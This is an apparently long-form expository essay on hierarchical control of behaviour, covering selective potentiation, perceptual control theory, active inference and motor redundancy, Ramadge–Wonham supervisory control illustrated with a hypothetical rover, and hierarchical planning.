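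Physiological experiments can answer the charge of metaphor by varying readiness and trigger separately. MacDonnell and Flynn set the current themselves and then tested the cat with a touch. A hormone injection allows the same with the female rat. For most motives in most animals, nobody can control the internal state so directly, and there the charge is stronger.

### Tinbergen's hierarchy of instincts

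*The Study of Instinct* (1951), by the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, anticipated Gallistel's account of motivation by describing instincts as a hierarchy of centres in the nervous system. Its main example is the male stickleback, a small fish. In spring, the lengthening days put the male into a reproductive state, and he moves to shallow water. Once he finds a suitable territory, he becomes ready to fight, build a nest, court females and later look after the eggs. A rival male triggers fighting, and the kind of fighting depends on what the rival does. The owner bites a rival that bites and chases one that flees.

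Each level thus narrows the range of behaviour, and the surroundings determine which behaviour within that range occurs. This is very close to selective potentiation, but the theories differ in what passes from level to level. In Tinbergen's model, motivational impulses flow down from a higher centre and meet a block at each lower one, which the right stimulus removes. Until then, the impulses drive the animal to search for that stimulus.

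Tinbergen's model is attractive partly because it explains why a hungry animal searches when no food is in view. Gallistel's theory can explain this too, if hunger readies exploration along with chasing and biting. But his theory has to include exploration among the readied behaviours, whereas in Tinbergen's model the search happens because the impulses have no other outlet.

The impulses are also the model's main weakness. If they build up behind a block, an animal that has had no chance to perform a behaviour should become more and more eager to perform it, and performing it should use the impulses up. Some behaviours seem to fit this prediction, but many don't. Readiness is only a setting, like a thermostat's, so it doesn't build up while the behaviour goes unperformed.

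In *Unitary Drives* (1959), Robert Hinde raised a difficulty for both theories, which is that behaviours that supposedly share one drive often fail to rise and fall together. A rat may drink more after one treatment and work harder for water after another. If so, "thirst" cannot be a single variable that readies all of its behaviours equally. Gallistel's theory can accommodate this, because a higher unit may raise the readiness of each lower unit by a different amount, but the theory then predicts less about any one lower unit.

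### Are the units real, and is the order a hierarchy?

Some commentators on the précis doubted Gallistel's elementary units of behaviour. John Fentress titled his commentary "Network foci in integrated action: Units or something else?" John Hollerbach's title contrasted elementary units of behaviour with "effective procedures", a term from the theory of computation for step-by-step methods.

The cat's paw shows why the doubt is reasonable. The spinal cord can be described as containing either two reflexes, bending and straightening, which the stepping circuit readies in turn, or a single network whose response to a touch depends on its current state. Both descriptions predict the same movements, so preferring the first requires evidence that the two responses use at least partly different cells, or that each can occur in other combinations.

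Experiments on frogs provide some evidence of that second kind. In *Linear Combinations of Primitives in Vertebrate Motor Control*, Mussa-Ivaldi, Giszter and Bizzi (1994) stimulated points in the severed spinal cord and measured the force at the ankle with the leg in many positions. Each point produced a characteristic pattern of forces. When they stimulated two points together, the result was usually close to the sum of the two patterns, as one would expect if the cord contained separable units. However, these units are patterns of force and don't correspond neatly to reflexes, oscillators and servomechanisms.

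The other doubt concerns the hierarchy. Von Holst had shown that a fish's fins can each beat to their own rhythm yet coordinate by influencing one another, without a higher unit setting the timing. A different problem goes back to Warren McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), which Michael Arbib cited in his commentary. McCulloch imagined an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A small circuit can produce these choices, but no top-to-bottom ranking can describe them.

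Gallistel's theory can account for both, although this makes the hierarchy looser. He counts the coupling of oscillators, like potentiation, as one of the ways in which units combine. His hierarchy is also a lattice, in which a lower unit can be under several higher ones. For example, the circuit for walking serves feeding, mating and escape. The theory can't easily accommodate McCulloch's circle if it turns out to be common among an animal's motives. Hunger, fear and sex would then suppress one another in a ring, with no unit at the top determining which one prevails.

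The question of goals does not depend heavily on these disputes. The invented predator recovers its prey because the right responses are ready at the same time and each has a suitable trigger, whether those responses are separate circuits or states of one network.

### New routes to a goal

Potentiation selects from behaviours an animal already has. The triggers can put them in a new order, as when the prey escapes twice and the predator chases, grabs, chases and grabs again. But each step still depends on a stimulus present at the time. The précis leaves open how motivation combines with "a learned representation of the world" to produce novel sequences.

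Norman Maier's *Reasoning in White Rats* (1929) describes the kind of behaviour that has to be explained. Maier let rats explore three tables joined by raised runways, then fed them on one table and put them down on another. The rats tended to go to the table where they had just eaten, even though the table with food changed from test to test. Hunger could ready running and turning, but neither hunger nor the runways, which were the same every day, could determine which runway to take. The rats had to combine what they knew of the layout with where they had last eaten.

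Gallistel thought that the representation of space, which he found even in the digger wasp, was a promising place to study this. In *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, Gallistel (2000) uses the example of an ant that forages far from its nest. The ant wanders out on a crooked path and, once it has food, runs home in a nearly straight line. If an experimenter then moves it elsewhere, it runs to where its nest would have been.

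The ant can do this by keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. Suppose it has gone a net 30 metres east and 40 metres north. Its nest is then 50 metres away, somewhat west of south. If someone carries it 100 metres east and lets it go, it should run 50 metres on the same compass course and arrive about 100 metres east of the nest. The ant runs this course even though the right stimulus for going home is missing, so no smell or landmark at the release point can have triggered it.

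Potentiation still plays a part, since finding food presumably makes the ant readier to run home and less ready to search. The theory could even be stretched to cover direction by supposing that the ant has a separate unit for running in each compass direction and readies one of them. But the running total would still have to determine which one, and the theory of selective potentiation includes no mechanism for computing that total.

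Skilled hand movements, Gallistel's other promising area, also require more than readiness. In *An Oscillation Theory of Handwriting* (1981), Hollerbach modelled the pen as driven by a vertical and a horizontal oscillator while the hand drifts steadily to the right. Without adjustment, the oscillators draw a row of identical loops. Changing the size and relative timing of the two rhythms turns the loops into letters. A writer can learn a new letter without acquiring a new oscillator, but the higher level has to give the oscillators particular values at particular moments, which it can't do just by making them more or less ready.

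## Passing down a target and leaving the movement to feedback

A higher level can direct a lower one without dictating its movements by sending it a target value for some sensed quantity. The lower level then uses a feedback loop, varying its output to bring the quantity to that value. The target is called the reference value, which engineers also call a set point.

Central heating can work this way. One controller compares the room's temperature with 20°C and uses the difference to set a target temperature for the radiator water. A second controller compares the water's temperature with that target and adjusts the burner. Engineers call this cascade control because the higher controller's output becomes the lower one's reference value. If the gas pressure drops, the lower controller can open the gas valve further before the room cools noticeably.

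### One loop

Let r be the reference value, p the sensed quantity, o the controller's output, and d the disturbance, meaning everything else that moves the quantity. The controller multiplies the error, r − p, by a gain G. The output and the disturbance then add up:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

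With G = 50, r = 10 and d = 5, the sensed quantity is 505/51, or about 9.9. A fixed output of 10, which would be exactly right if nothing interfered, gives 15.

| Disturbance | Output with feedback | Sensed quantity with feedback | Sensed quantity with a fixed output of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 15 |

The output falls by nearly as much as the disturbance rises, although the controller has no sensor for the disturbance. When there is no disturbance, the fixed output does slightly better, because this kind of loop produces output only when some error remains. A higher gain shrinks that error, and engineers can remove it by adding a term that accumulates past errors.

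### Two loops, and why the lower one is usually faster

In a two-level version, the output of a higher controller, also with a gain of 50, sets the lower loop's reference value. The higher controller senses its own quantity, which equals the lower quantity plus a second disturbance. If its reference value is 10 and both disturbances are 5, its quantity settles at about 9.9. The lower disturbance contributes only 0.002 of that, because the lower loop cancels nearly all of it. The higher controller therefore doesn't need to correct for disturbances in the lower loop, as long as the lower quantity closely follows its reference.

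These equations give the values at which the loops settle, if they do settle. Whether they do so smoothly depends on timing. In another made-up pair of loops, both levels sense the same quantity p, to keep the algebra short. The lower loop moves p towards its reference R at a rate a, and the higher loop changes R in proportion to its own error, at a rate b:

dp/dt = a(R − p)

dR/dt = b(r − p)

Starting from rest, p reaches r without overshooting only if the lower loop's rate, a, is at least four times the higher loop's rate, b. If the two rates are equal, p overshoots by 16%. If a is a quarter of b, p overshoots by 44%. While the lower loop lags, the higher controller still detects an error, so it keeps raising R even after R is high enough. By the time p reaches r, R is too high. A slow lower loop can still work if the higher controller waits, or uses a model to predict the delayed effect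 of the targets it has already sent.

Speech seems to follow the usual order, with faster feedback loops below slower ones. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) cites experiments in which muscles responded within about 20 milliseconds to a push on the jaw, whereas speakers typically took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond when the sound of their own voice was altered.

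### Perceptual control theory

William Powers extended cascade control to the whole nervous system in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). His perceptual control theory puts feedback loops at every level, and each level acts by adjusting the reference values of the one below. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) lists his levels, which rise from stimulus intensity through sensations, configurations, transitions, sequences and relationships to programmes, principles and "system concepts". Only the bottom level acts directly on the outside world. Cools, in *Brain and Behavior*, therefore uses the term "behavioral commands" only for signals to muscles and glands.

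According to Powers, higher levels specify perceptions and never movements. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps the view of the lane steady by turning the wheel against each gust. The wheel's movements mirror the wind, just as the outputs in the table mirror the disturbance. Someone who recorded only the wind and the wheel might conclude that the wind controls the driver's hands. It is easy to overlook what the driver is controlling, the car's position in the lane, because it hardly changes.

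The theory also changes how to classify behaviour. In Cools's example, a rat that has just been bitten by another may threaten its attacker or freeze. A classification by function would call threatening offensive and freezing defensive. Cools groups them together because the bitten rat does either one to stop the biting.

"Control of perception" literally means that a loop controls its sensor's reading. If the sensor in the one-loop example reads 3 too high and nothing else interferes, the loop holds the reading near 10 and the real quantity near 6.9.

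Researchers can find out what a person is controlling by disturbing a quantity and seeing whether the person cancels the effect. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* sets out the steps: researchers establish what the person can sense, then how the person can affect it, and then introduce disturbances. If a push that should move a quantity from 10 to 15 leaves it at 9.9, the person is probably controlling it. But a marble in a bowl also resists pushes, so researchers should check that the resistance disappears when the person can no longer sense the quantity.

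### The evidence from tracking

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from tracking tasks. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, asked 20 adults to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably up and down a screen. Each person did 45 one-minute runs for the analysis, 15 of them at least a week after the others. The model was a single loop that updated the joystick's position 60 times a second:

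o(t) = o(t − 1) + [K × e(t − τ) − D × o(t − 1)] × Δt

Here e is the difference between the reference value and the sensed gap between cursor and target, τ is the person's delay, K is the gain, D is a damping term and Δt is the time step. Parker and colleagues fitted K, D, τ and the reference value to each person's first 15 runs, then used the model to simulate the later runs.

The simulated cursor was very close to the real one. In later runs on the same day, the average error was 2.05% of the target's range when the model came from the same person, and 2.11% when it came from other people. In the final session the figures were 1.82% and 1.91%. Each run supplied about 3,600 cursor positions and the model had only four adjustable numbers, so overfitting is not a serious concern.

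A bigger problem is that people's own models fit them only very slightly better than other people's models did. The difference is statistically reliable, but its small size suggests that a model of any competent tracker will fit any other competent tracker fairly well. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the targets moved slowly and that people performed close to the ceiling. The good fit shows that a feedback loop is enough to reproduce this behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other controllers that would track equally well.

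Parker and colleagues also argue that the model should include the reference value. Other researchers usually set it to zero, because the instruction is to keep the cursor on the target. When the analysis included it, the parameters explained 41.3% of the variation in the model's accuracy, up from 36.5%. This is weak evidence that people were aiming for a gap they had chosen, because a slight bias in how they saw the marks could also produce a steady gap, which the same parameter would capture.

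The evidence is also narrow. By about 2020, researchers had published 13 studies, with 53 participants in all, that used the theory's models to simulate tracking. None modelled the learning process the theory proposes. Studies of people tracking a dot provide little evidence about whether the brain controls "principles" by adjusting the reference values of "programmes".

### Delays and wrong turns

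Delay causes another difficulty. People follow an unpredictable target with a lag of about a fifth of a second, but the lag can disappear when the target swings back and forth regularly. Many researchers infer that the brain predicts the target's path. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, suggest the simpler explanation that people see a moving target slightly ahead of its true position, by an amount that depends on its speed. A loop that controls this extrapolated position needs no model of the path.

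Extrapolating the target's position from its last sensed speed would correct much of the error caused by the delay, but not all of it. Suppose the target swings back and forth once every two seconds and the delay is 0.2 seconds. The delayed position is wrong by up to 62% of the swing's amplitude. Extrapolation reduces the maximum error to 20%, and something else has to correct the remainder. Extrapolation is also a small amount of prediction within perception, so the disagreement is partly about how much prediction the brain needs and where it happens.

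Simple feedback also works only if increasing the output always moves the error in the same direction. Someone reversing a car with a trailer has to turn the wheel the opposite way from usual, and a feedback loop that didn't make this switch would make each error bigger. Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and De Schutter (2020), in *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control*, simulated networks that learn which outputs reduce which errors. Their basic learning rule fails if the direction changes with the situation, so they had to add a second mechanism, trained by reward, to control a pendulum whose angle signal jumped when it completed a full turn. A hierarchy of reference values may therefore need a level that changes how the loops below it are connected, as well as levels that change their targets.

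### Ten newtons from two fingers

A single reference value usually leaves many ways to reach it. Suppose someone has to press on a fixed plate with two fingers so that the forces add up to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Five newtons from each finger will do, and so will 3 and 7, or any other pair on the line

f₁ + f₂ = 10

The body has more joints and muscles than most tasks require, so something has to determine which combination it uses. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made this a central problem in the study of movement. Even after practice, people achieve the same result with a slightly different movement each time, which *Affordances for throwing* calls "repetition without repetition".

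Feedback can solve the two-finger problem without anyone choosing how to split the force. If both fingers receive the same error signal, with a gain of 50 each, they settle at 4.95 newtons apiece, for a total of 9.9. If the first finger can produce only 2 newtons, the remaining error makes the second press with about 7.8, and the total is still about 9.8.

John Scholz and Gregor Schöner (1999) developed a way to find out which quantity such a system controls. In the two-finger case, all combinations of forces on the line f₁ + f₂ = 10 produce the same total. Scholz and Schöner called such a set of combinations the uncontrolled manifold. If a person controls the total, repeated presses should vary more along the line than across it, because only variation across the line changes the total.

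Suppose two fingers press together, and each finger's force varies from press to press with a standard deviation of 1 newton. If the fingers vary independently, the variance is 1 both along the line of constant total force and across it, and the total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 newtons. If their forces have a correlation of −0.9, so that one usually presses less when the other presses more, the variance is 1.9 along the line and only 0.1 across it. The total's standard deviation drops to about 0.45 newtons, even though each finger is as variable as before.

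Scholz and Schöner applied the analysis to people standing up from a chair. The joints varied mostly in ways that kept the body's centre of mass on its usual path. People controlled the position of the head and hands less consistently.

This pattern is not always evidence of a controller in the nervous system. If two fingers hold up a stationary 10-newton weight, their upward forces must physically add up to 10 newtons. Fingers pressing on a fixed plate have no such constraint, so the person must produce the coordination. This doesn't seem to require sensation in every finger, since *Force-stabilizing synergies can be retained by coordinating sensory-blocked and sensory-intact digits* reports that the coordination can survive when some digits have lost sensation.

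*Effect of Kinetic Degrees of Freedom on Multi-Finger Synergies and Task Performance* contrasts two views researchers have held about what the variation means. In the first, the brain looks for a single best combination, so any variation may be a mistake. In the second, the brain uses a family of combinations, and the way they vary together is part of how it controls the task.

In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan offered a way to combine these views. They showed that a controller that minimises both task errors and its own effort will produce a family of solutions. It corrects deviations that interfere with the task and mostly leaves the others alone, because each correction takes effort and, since muscles are noisy, can introduce new errors. They called this the minimal intervention principle.

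Suppose the two fingers need to produce a total of 10 newtons and are pressing with 6 and 4. Separate reference values of 5 would make each finger correct by 1 newton, although the total is already right. A controller that follows the minimal intervention principle would make no correction. If the forces are 6 and 5, separate reference values would make the first finger correct by 1 newton, whereas the optimal correction takes half a newton off each. If effort grows with the square of the correction, the optimal correction takes half as much effort.

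The number of reference values therefore matters as well as the kind of command. Two reference values of 5 still leave the muscles some latitude, but they fix how the total is split, which the task doesn't require. A single reference value of 10 for the total leaves the split open.

### Predictions instead of commands

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, argue that the motor cortex, a region at the top of the brain, sends the spinal cord predictions of what the muscles and joints will feel like. On the usual account, it works out commands for the muscles. Their argument is based on active inference, a theory in which the brain reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. It can do so by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by making the prediction come true, which is action.

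On this theory, the brain bends a straight arm by predicting the sensations of a bent one. The stretch sensors in the biceps then signal more stretch than predicted. In the spinal cord, this mismatch excites the nerve cells that drive the biceps, and the muscle shortens until the mismatch disappears. The prediction works as a reference value for a reflex, and *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* calls it a "set point".

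An earlier version of this idea failed. In 1953 Patrick Merton proposed that the brain sets a muscle's length indirectly, by adjusting its stretch sensors and letting the stretch reflex bring the muscle to that length. But later recordings showed that the nerve cells that adjust the sensors and those that drive the muscle fire together, not one after the other. The reflex also has too little gain. In the one-loop equation, with a gain of 1 instead of 50, a reference of 10 brings the sensed quantity only to 5, and a disturbance of 5 then moves it to 7.5.

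Merton's idea gave way to threshold control theory, in which the brain sets the length at which a muscle starts to resist stretching. Suppose this threshold is 10 centimetres and the muscle pulls with 2 newtons for every centimetre beyond it. The muscle will balance a load of 4 newtons at 12 centimetres and a load of 8 newtons at 14. The brain sends the same signal in both cases. The signal fixes the relation between force and length, and the load determines the final length.

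Adams and colleagues propose a test for distinguishing predictions from commands. A command should drive its muscle the same way whatever the limb is doing, whereas a prediction describes a result, so the muscle activity needed to achieve it should depend on where the limb is. Michael Graziano's experiments on monkeys seem to favour predictions. Stimulating a point in the motor cortex activated the biceps or the triceps to different degrees depending on how bent the arm was, and half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place from any starting position. But half a second of strong current is far from normal activity and can take over the cortex's whole output, so the experiments may reveal little about the signals the cortex normally sends.

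The anatomical argument is less direct. In the visual system, forward connections, which run towards higher areas, differ from backward ones in which cell layers they link, how widely they spread, and whether they drive their targets or only modulate them. Adams and colleagues found that descending motor connections resemble backward visual connections on every test except the layer in which they begin. Their theory holds that backward connections carry predictions, so they conclude that descending motor connections do too. Anyone who doubts their theory of vision has little reason to accept that conclusion. Selective potentiation would also require modulating connections, so the anatomy doesn't show that the descending signals are predictions.

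Cutting off sensation should provide a clearer test, because it leaves nothing to compare with the prediction. In the late 1970s Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi severed the sensory nerves from monkeys' arms. The monkeys could still point to a target without seeing the arm, even if the experimenters had pushed it aside just before the movement. The springiness of the muscles could explain this, much as the shape of a bowl returns a marble to the bottom. The result is hard to explain if every correction depends on sensing a mismatch.

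### Beliefs, desires and the speaking voice

Active inference also faces theoretical objections. It is supposed to avoid the hard calculation of which muscle commands will achieve a desired result, but *Embodied skillful performance* argues that it only appears to. Many arm postures reach the same cup, so the cup's position on a table doesn't determine how the elbow should feel. Something still has to turn that position into one set of predicted sensations, which is a form of Bernstein's problem.

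Another objection is that active inference blurs the difference between believing and wanting. While the hand is moving to the cup, a single prediction has to represent both where the hand is and where it should be. Active inference handles this by adjusting "precision", the weight it gives to a prediction relative to the senses. The arm moves only if the prediction outweighs the evidence that the hand is not there yet. But people monitor and correct their movements as they make them, which requires attention to that evidence. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a reply by Ryan Smith and others, who assign beliefs and desires to different prediction errors at different levels. That reply is plausible, but it restores a distinction between the expected state and the desired one. This brings the theory closer to that of Powers, who kept reference values separate from perceptions.

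The two theories still differ over anticipation. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes the view that only active inference lets control act before feedback arrives. In the spinal loop, though, a prediction has the same function as one of Powers's reference values.

In their 2026 review, Bradshaw and colleagues compare active inference with two established models of speech, DIVA and state feedback control. In DIVA, the brain adds a stored sequence of motor commands to corrections from feedback. In state feedback control, the brain compares the desired state of the mouth with an estimate of its current state and computes commands from the difference. Active inference needs no separate motor commands, but it requires the speaker to sense the positions of the tongue, jaw and lips.

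Researchers have tried to test this by numbing speakers' mouths, and found effects on speech ranging from negligible to significant. The samples were small, one common nerve block fails in perhaps 20 to 25% of cases, and the anaesthetics probably removed touch but not the sense of position. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that the claim is hard to evaluate for now. The 2026 wiring diagram of the fly's brain and nerve cord doesn't settle it either, because wiring alone can't show whether a descending signal carries a target or a command.

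### What a reference value leaves open

How the mechanism fits the distinction between options and commands is clearer than the biology. A reference value commands an outcome and leaves the means open. Suppose the disturbance in the one-loop example is −5 or 5, equally often, so that the output is 14.7 or 4.9 respectively. If the output counts as the behaviour, the reference value leaves one bit of uncertainty about it, and knowing the disturbance removes that bit. If the sensed quantity counts as the behaviour, the reference value almost completely determines it, because it is either 9.7 or 9.9. A fixed output of 10 instead commands the means and leaves the outcome to the disturbance.

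When the higher level commands only the outcome, it has less to learn. Verduzco-Flores and colleagues point out that it has to learn only the desired value, because the feedback controller handles how to reach it. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, note that researchers who build learning systems with subgoals have independently rediscovered this advantage.

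A higher level can also leave part of the outcome open. In DIVA, the target for a speech sound is a region that changes over time, and the feedback controller corrects the voice only when it leaves that region. The speaker can therefore vary the sound within the region, unless the region is so narrow that it works like a single reference value.

The lower loop will hold a bad target as firmly as a good one. If someone opens a window in winter, the room controller may raise the target for the radiator water to 80°C, and the lower loop will keep the water there until the target changes. It has no sensor for the window or the fuel bill, so any limit on the water's temperature has to come from elsewhere.

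## Ruling options out while keeping the goal reachable

A cut-out that turns off the burner at 70°C would provide such a limit for the radiator water. It sets no target and leaves the two heating controllers free to act below 70°C. Prohibitions must prevent the harm while keeping the goal reachable. A cut-out set at 25°C would protect the pipes just as well, but in winter the room might never get warm.

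### A supervisor that can only forbid

Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), developed a mathematical theory of control by prohibition. It covers systems that change through separate events, such as a factory where machines take parts, finish them and break down. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of the possible next ones, but it can't make any event happen.

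Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), call an event controllable if the supervisor can disable it and uncontrollable if it can't. Machine breakdowns and lost network packets are uncontrollable. After each event, the supervisor selects which events to enable next and must always include the uncontrollable ones.

This restricts what a supervisor can enforce. Let L be the set of all sequences of events that could physically occur, and let K be the set that the designer wants to permit, including the beginning of every permitted sequence. If Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, K is controllable when

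KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

The left-hand side takes each permitted sequence, adds one uncontrollable event, and keeps the results that could physically occur. K must contain all of these results. Otherwise the system could leave K through an event that the supervisor cannot prevent.

A supervisor could keep the system within K and still let it get stuck, so controllability alone doesn't keep the goal reachable. The designer therefore marks certain states that represent completed tasks. The system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of permitted events leads to a marked state.

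Many supervisors may meet both conditions, some of them far stricter than necessary. The maximally permissive supervisor allows every sequence that any acceptable supervisor would allow. It exists because merging the sets of sequences that acceptable supervisors allow produces another acceptable set. Each sequence's original set already contains its uncontrollable continuations and a way to a marked state, and merging removes neither. The union of all acceptable sets is therefore the largest acceptable set.

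### A rover and one gust of wind

A hypothetical rover shows how these conditions combine. Each move takes it one step away from home or one step back and uses one unit of charge. Waiting uses none. At most one gust of wind in total may strike, at any time, and it drains one unit. The supervisor can disable moves but not the gust, and home is the marked state.

Suppose the rover is at home with 3 units. It may take one step out, because it would have 2 units left, enough to lose one to the gust and still get back. It may not take a second step, because it would then be two steps from home with only 1 unit.

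With 2 units left and the gust still possible, the supervisor has to forbid leaving. One step out, the rover would have 1 unit, exactly enough to return in calm weather, but it would be stranded if the gust came first. The supervisor can prevent the sequence "out, gust" only by disabling "out", even though "out" looks harmless by itself.

The general method for finding the maximally permissive supervisor works backwards in the same way. It removes the states from which the system can't reach a marked state, then the states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one. These removals may leave other states with no path to a marked state, so the method repeats both steps until there are no more states to remove. The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one.

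| Charge at home | Furthest permitted distance, gust still possible | Furthest permitted distance, gust already over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

With 2 units of charge, the rover may leave only if the gust has already struck, so the supervisor's choice must depend on more than the current charge. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, that choice can depend on the whole sequence of events so far, but here the supervisor only has to record whether the gust has struck.

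The choice of marked states matters as much as the choice of prohibitions. If home is the marked state, keeping a rover with 2 units at home is an acceptable solution. Suppose instead that the task is to photograph a rock one step away and return, and the designer marks only the states in which the rover has done both. With 2 units and the gust still possible, no supervisor is acceptable, because the rover might be stranded if it leaves and can't take the photograph if it stays. With 3 units, an acceptable supervisor exists again.

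### Permission without movement

Even with 3 units, the supervisor only enables the step out and doesn't force the rover to take it. The rover may stay at home forever, or it may take the step and then wait beside the rock forever. In either case, the system is nonblocking because home remains reachable throughout, but the rover never brings the photograph home.

Something below the supervisor has to supply the movement, but here it can be very crude. Suppose the rover has no information about the rock or its home, photographs whatever is in front of it, and each minute has a one-in-two chance of making some permitted move. The supervisor's prohibitions provide all the direction, because they allow only one step out followed by one step back. The rover therefore completes the task within ten minutes about 99% of the time.

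An agent that keeps moving may still never reach its goal if the permitted moves include a loop. Ramadge and Wonham describe a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. A supervisor opens and closes doors so that the two never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. The only door it can't close lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. Once the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam most of the maze. The cat could then go back and forth between rooms 1 and 3 forever, never returning to its starting room even though it is always able to.

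The maze example also depends on an idealisation in Ramadge and Wonham's basic model, which lets only one event happen at a time. At the start, the cat and the mouse each have an open door, and as soon as one of them leaves, the supervisor closes the other's door. If both left at the same instant, the cat would be in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, and neither could then make a safe move. Ramadge and Wonham acknowledge that a best supervisor may not exist once a model includes simultaneous events or communication delays.

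Golaszewski and Ramadge's *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* later extended the theory to controllers that can make certain events happen. In control-hierarchy terms, such a controller can issue commands as well as remove options.

### When prohibitions accumulate

Prohibitions from different sources can together block a goal that each alone leaves reachable. Suppose the rover has two routes home, one northern and one southern. One supervisor closes the northern route because of loose rock, and another closes the southern one because it crosses a protected area, so the rover has no way home. Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of permitted sequences nonconflicting if every beginning found in both sets can continue to a complete sequence that is also in both. Two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together only if the sets of completed tasks they allow are nonconflicting.

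One supervisor for the whole system would avoid such conflicts, but computing it may take too long because the number of joint states grows so quickly. Ten machines that can each be idle, working or broken have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that standard methods easily find a supervisor that observes everything, but that the problem is intractable in general when the supervisor observes the system imperfectly.

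The higher level can ignore most of the detail so that it has fewer states to consider, but it may then allow a course of action that the lower level can't carry out.

### Which details a plan can omit

Researchers on automated planning have studied this risk. Their planners often begin with an abstract plan that ignores some of the conditions for acting, then fill in the missing steps. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describe a robot that must go through a closed door into another room and leave the door closed. If the abstract plan ignores whether doors are open, it has a single step, "go to the other room". The planner then adds "open the door" before that step and "close the door" after it.

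Omitting the door is safe because the robot can always open it. Suppose there are two doors, and one is locked with no key. An abstract plan that goes through the locked door looks just as good as one that uses the other door, but adding detail can't make it work. The planner has to return to the abstract level and start again.

A hierarchy in which this never happens has the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang (1991) define in *The Downward Refinement Property*. In such a hierarchy, if a problem has a detailed solution, then every abstract solution can be refined into a detailed one without backtracking between levels. Bacchus and Yang also give conditions that guarantee the property and that a computer can check quickly.

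When the property holds, an abstract plan can greatly reduce the search. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with three possible actions at each. A blind search may have to consider about 3.5 billion sequences. If an abstract plan divides the task into four independent stretches of five steps, the planner has to consider at most 972 sequences (4 × 3⁵), though it must also find the abstract plan.

Bacchus and Yang describe the property as a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". In experiments with two planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined; otherwise, it sometimes made the search less efficient. A high success rate at each level may not be enough if there are many levels. If a plan has a 90% chance of being refinable at each of five levels, and the chances are independent, the planner reaches the lowest level without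 backtracking only 59% of the time. The stretches also have to be independent. If how the robot completes one stretch determines whether it can complete the next, the planner may have to search them together, and most of the saving disappears.

### An action that works if some version of it works

A planner can also avoid dead ends by describing its high-level actions more accurately. In 2007 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed doing this with angelic semantics, which describes a high-level action by the set of states the agent could reach through the different ways of filling in its details. The action counts as achieving an outcome if at least one of those states has the outcome. The name reflects the assumption that the agent makes the remaining choices itself and can make them in its own interest. If an opponent made those choices, the action would count only if every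 way of filling in the details achieved the outcome.

Suppose the rover has 5 units, there is no gust, and the plan is to visit a ridge, return, and visit the ridge again. Each round trip takes 2 units over rock or 4 over sand. After the first trip, the rover could have 3 units or 1. It can make a second trip only if it has 3 units left and travels over rock, which leaves 1. At least one choice of paths therefore completes the plan, so the planner can adopt the plan without first choosing a path for either trip.

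But three of the four combinations of paths fail. If the rover crosses the sand on its first trip, it can't make the second. Angelic semantics guarantees that a good choice exists, but the lower level may not make it. Either the lower level has to consider the rest of the plan when it chooses, or the higher level has to forbid the sand. An employee with aims of their own might choose badly on purpose.

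Computing the exact set of reachable states can be as hard as working out all the details of a plan, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations: a smaller set of states the agent can definitely reach and a larger set that includes every state it might reach. The plan works if the goal is in the smaller set after the last action, and fails if the goal is outside the larger set. The planner needs more detail only when the goal is in the larger set but not the smaller one. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a doctorate, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key, too many for anyone to plan one by one.

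The rover can choose its path but can't control the gust, so it needs a way of choosing that succeeds whatever the gust does. With 5 units and a gust still possible, the plan to visit the ridge twice still works, because two trips over rock use 4 units and the gust can take only one. For cases like this, *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) proves that, given certain conditions linking the two levels, an agent with a strategy for completing a high-level task also has a strategy for completing some detailed version of it.

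### Prohibitions at two levels

Supervisors can also use abstraction. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) examines when a designer can find the maximally permissive supervisor for a simple high-level model and then fill in the details separately for each action.

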